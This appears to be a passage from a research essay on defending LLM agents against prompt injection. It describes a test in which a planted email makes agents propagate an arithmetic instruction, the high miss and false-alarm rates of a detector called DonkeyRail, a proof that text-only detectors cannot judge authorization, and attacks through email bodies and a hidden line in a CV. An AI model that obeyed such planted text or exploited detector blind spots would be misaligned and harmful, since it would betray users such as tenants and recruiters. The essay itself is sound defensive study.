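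In the test, a planted email told an agent to add seven to a ticket number, report the result and pass the instruction on. Each reply then went to a second agent and on to a third, with a new ticket number each time. Xiao counted an attack as successful only if both later agents added seven to their new numbers, which ruled out success by copying an old answer. Separately, the agents handled legitimate requests, half of which asked them to quote a harmless message or reuse it as a template.

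With gpt-6-luna, 19 of 72 attacks worked, and DonkeyRail missed 8 of those 19. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 that had correctly completed a quotation or template task. A stricter threshold reduced the false alerts to 15 but caught only 1 of the 19 working attacks. With gpt-6.1-sol, no attack worked, but DonkeyRail still flagged 98 of 192 legitimate replies. Blocking every flagged reply would have reduced that model's completed tasks from 188 to 93.

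These rates would not hold for ordinary email, where fewer requests call for copying. The attacks also all used the same arithmetic instruction. Still, some replies paraphrased the attacker's instruction and passed it on, while others repeated a document word for word because the user had asked for it, so the wording alone did not show whether the influence was permitted.

### The same text with two right answers

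Xiao also proves that no detector that reads only the text can get every decision right. Let *w* be a complete situation, including the user, the policy in force, the task, the retrieved documents and the proposed reply. Let O(*w*) be the text that the detector receives, and let A(*w*) be 1 if the policy permits the reply and 0 if it does not. Suppose two situations have O(*w*₀) = O(*w*₁) but A(*w*₀) ≠ A(*w*₁). A deterministic detector gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

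Guessing does not help. If the detector permits the reply with probability *p*, and the two situations are equally common, its expected accuracy is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

An agent's task, data and proposed output may not be enough to determine whether the output is authorized, a problem Xiao calls *authorization non-identifiability*. Xiao illustrated it with 64 pairs of cases in which an agent summarized someone's contact details. Within each pair, the task, the retrieved details and the proposed reply were byte-for-byte identical, but an outside policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A detector without the policy got 64 of the 128 decisions right, while one that checked the policy got all 128 right.

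The proof is a few lines long and the 128 cases could hardly have come out differently, but the result is useful because it identifies what is missing. The text-only bound limits how well an authorizer can tell a genuine notice from a forged one, whereas Xiao's result applies even when the authorizer has reliable information about who wrote every word.

Two tenants might send their agents the same request and receive the same genuine email from the same landlord. One tenant has a rule, stored with the bank, that forbids payments to the landlord until a repair dispute is settled, and the other has no such rule. The right decision differs between the two cases, but nothing in either context window shows the difference. A more capable model would do no better, but an authorizer that checks for the rule would decide both cases correctly.

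A capability can sometimes enforce such a rule. The first tenant could revoke the capability to pay the landlord until the dispute ends, so that neither the agent nor the authorizer would need to read about the dispute. This works for a rule that covers every payment to one payee, but less well for one that depends on a payment's purpose or a message's contents.

### The body of an email

Suppose a tenant asks the agent to write to the landlord about a broken boiler, and gives it a capability to send one email to the landlord's address. Text in a stranger's message leads the model to add that the tenant will move out at the end of the month. The capability doesn't prevent this harm because it restricts the recipient and the number of emails, but not what the body says.

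This matches the counterexample in which the deputy copies the attacker's value to a protected location. By Karp's definition it is not a confused deputy attack, because the tenant chose the recipient, but the landlord may still start looking for a new tenant.

Explicit tracking could stop this email if the harness could label the body correctly, but it would also stop an email that properly quoted the boiler manufacturer's advice. Developers can instead restrict what the field can contain. Silverlock's accounting agent is allowed to report to the finance team only in status codes and totals, which are enough for a nightly comparison of ledgers but not for describing a broken boiler.

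An open field can also leak secrets, as when a misled model tells the landlord how much money the tenant has in the bank. The theorems of Rajani and colleagues do not cover this case, even by analogy, because they protect only against unwanted writes. Any command in their language may use whatever read references it holds. A capability system can keep the bank balance from an agent that doesn't need it, but once an agent has legitimately read the balance, a capability to email the landlord does not stop it from disclosing the balance.

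### False text and no tool call

Every defence based on capabilities acts when a program tries to use a resource. In David C's example, a recruiter's model reads CVs and writes assessments without needing any power to send, pay or delete, so these defences never act. If a hidden line in one CV leads the model to recommend an interview, the harm comes when the recruiter believes the recommendation and uses their own authority to invite the candidate. Taking tools away from the model would not prevent this.

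A forged notice with a false account number can do similar harm. If the tenant asks for a summary, an accurate summary will include the number, and the tenant may then send money to that account by hand. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that a recent exploit was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead to the exploit.

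Miller made a related point in the July thread, writing that the confused deputy attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Tymshare's compiler had no false information about the billing file, but it lacked a way to tie each file to the right authority, which capabilities supply. A model that accepts a forged notice does have false information, and more precise authority does not correct it. The tenant can check the new number with the landlord by phone, and the recruiter can read the CV. Where nobody will make such checks and the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model.
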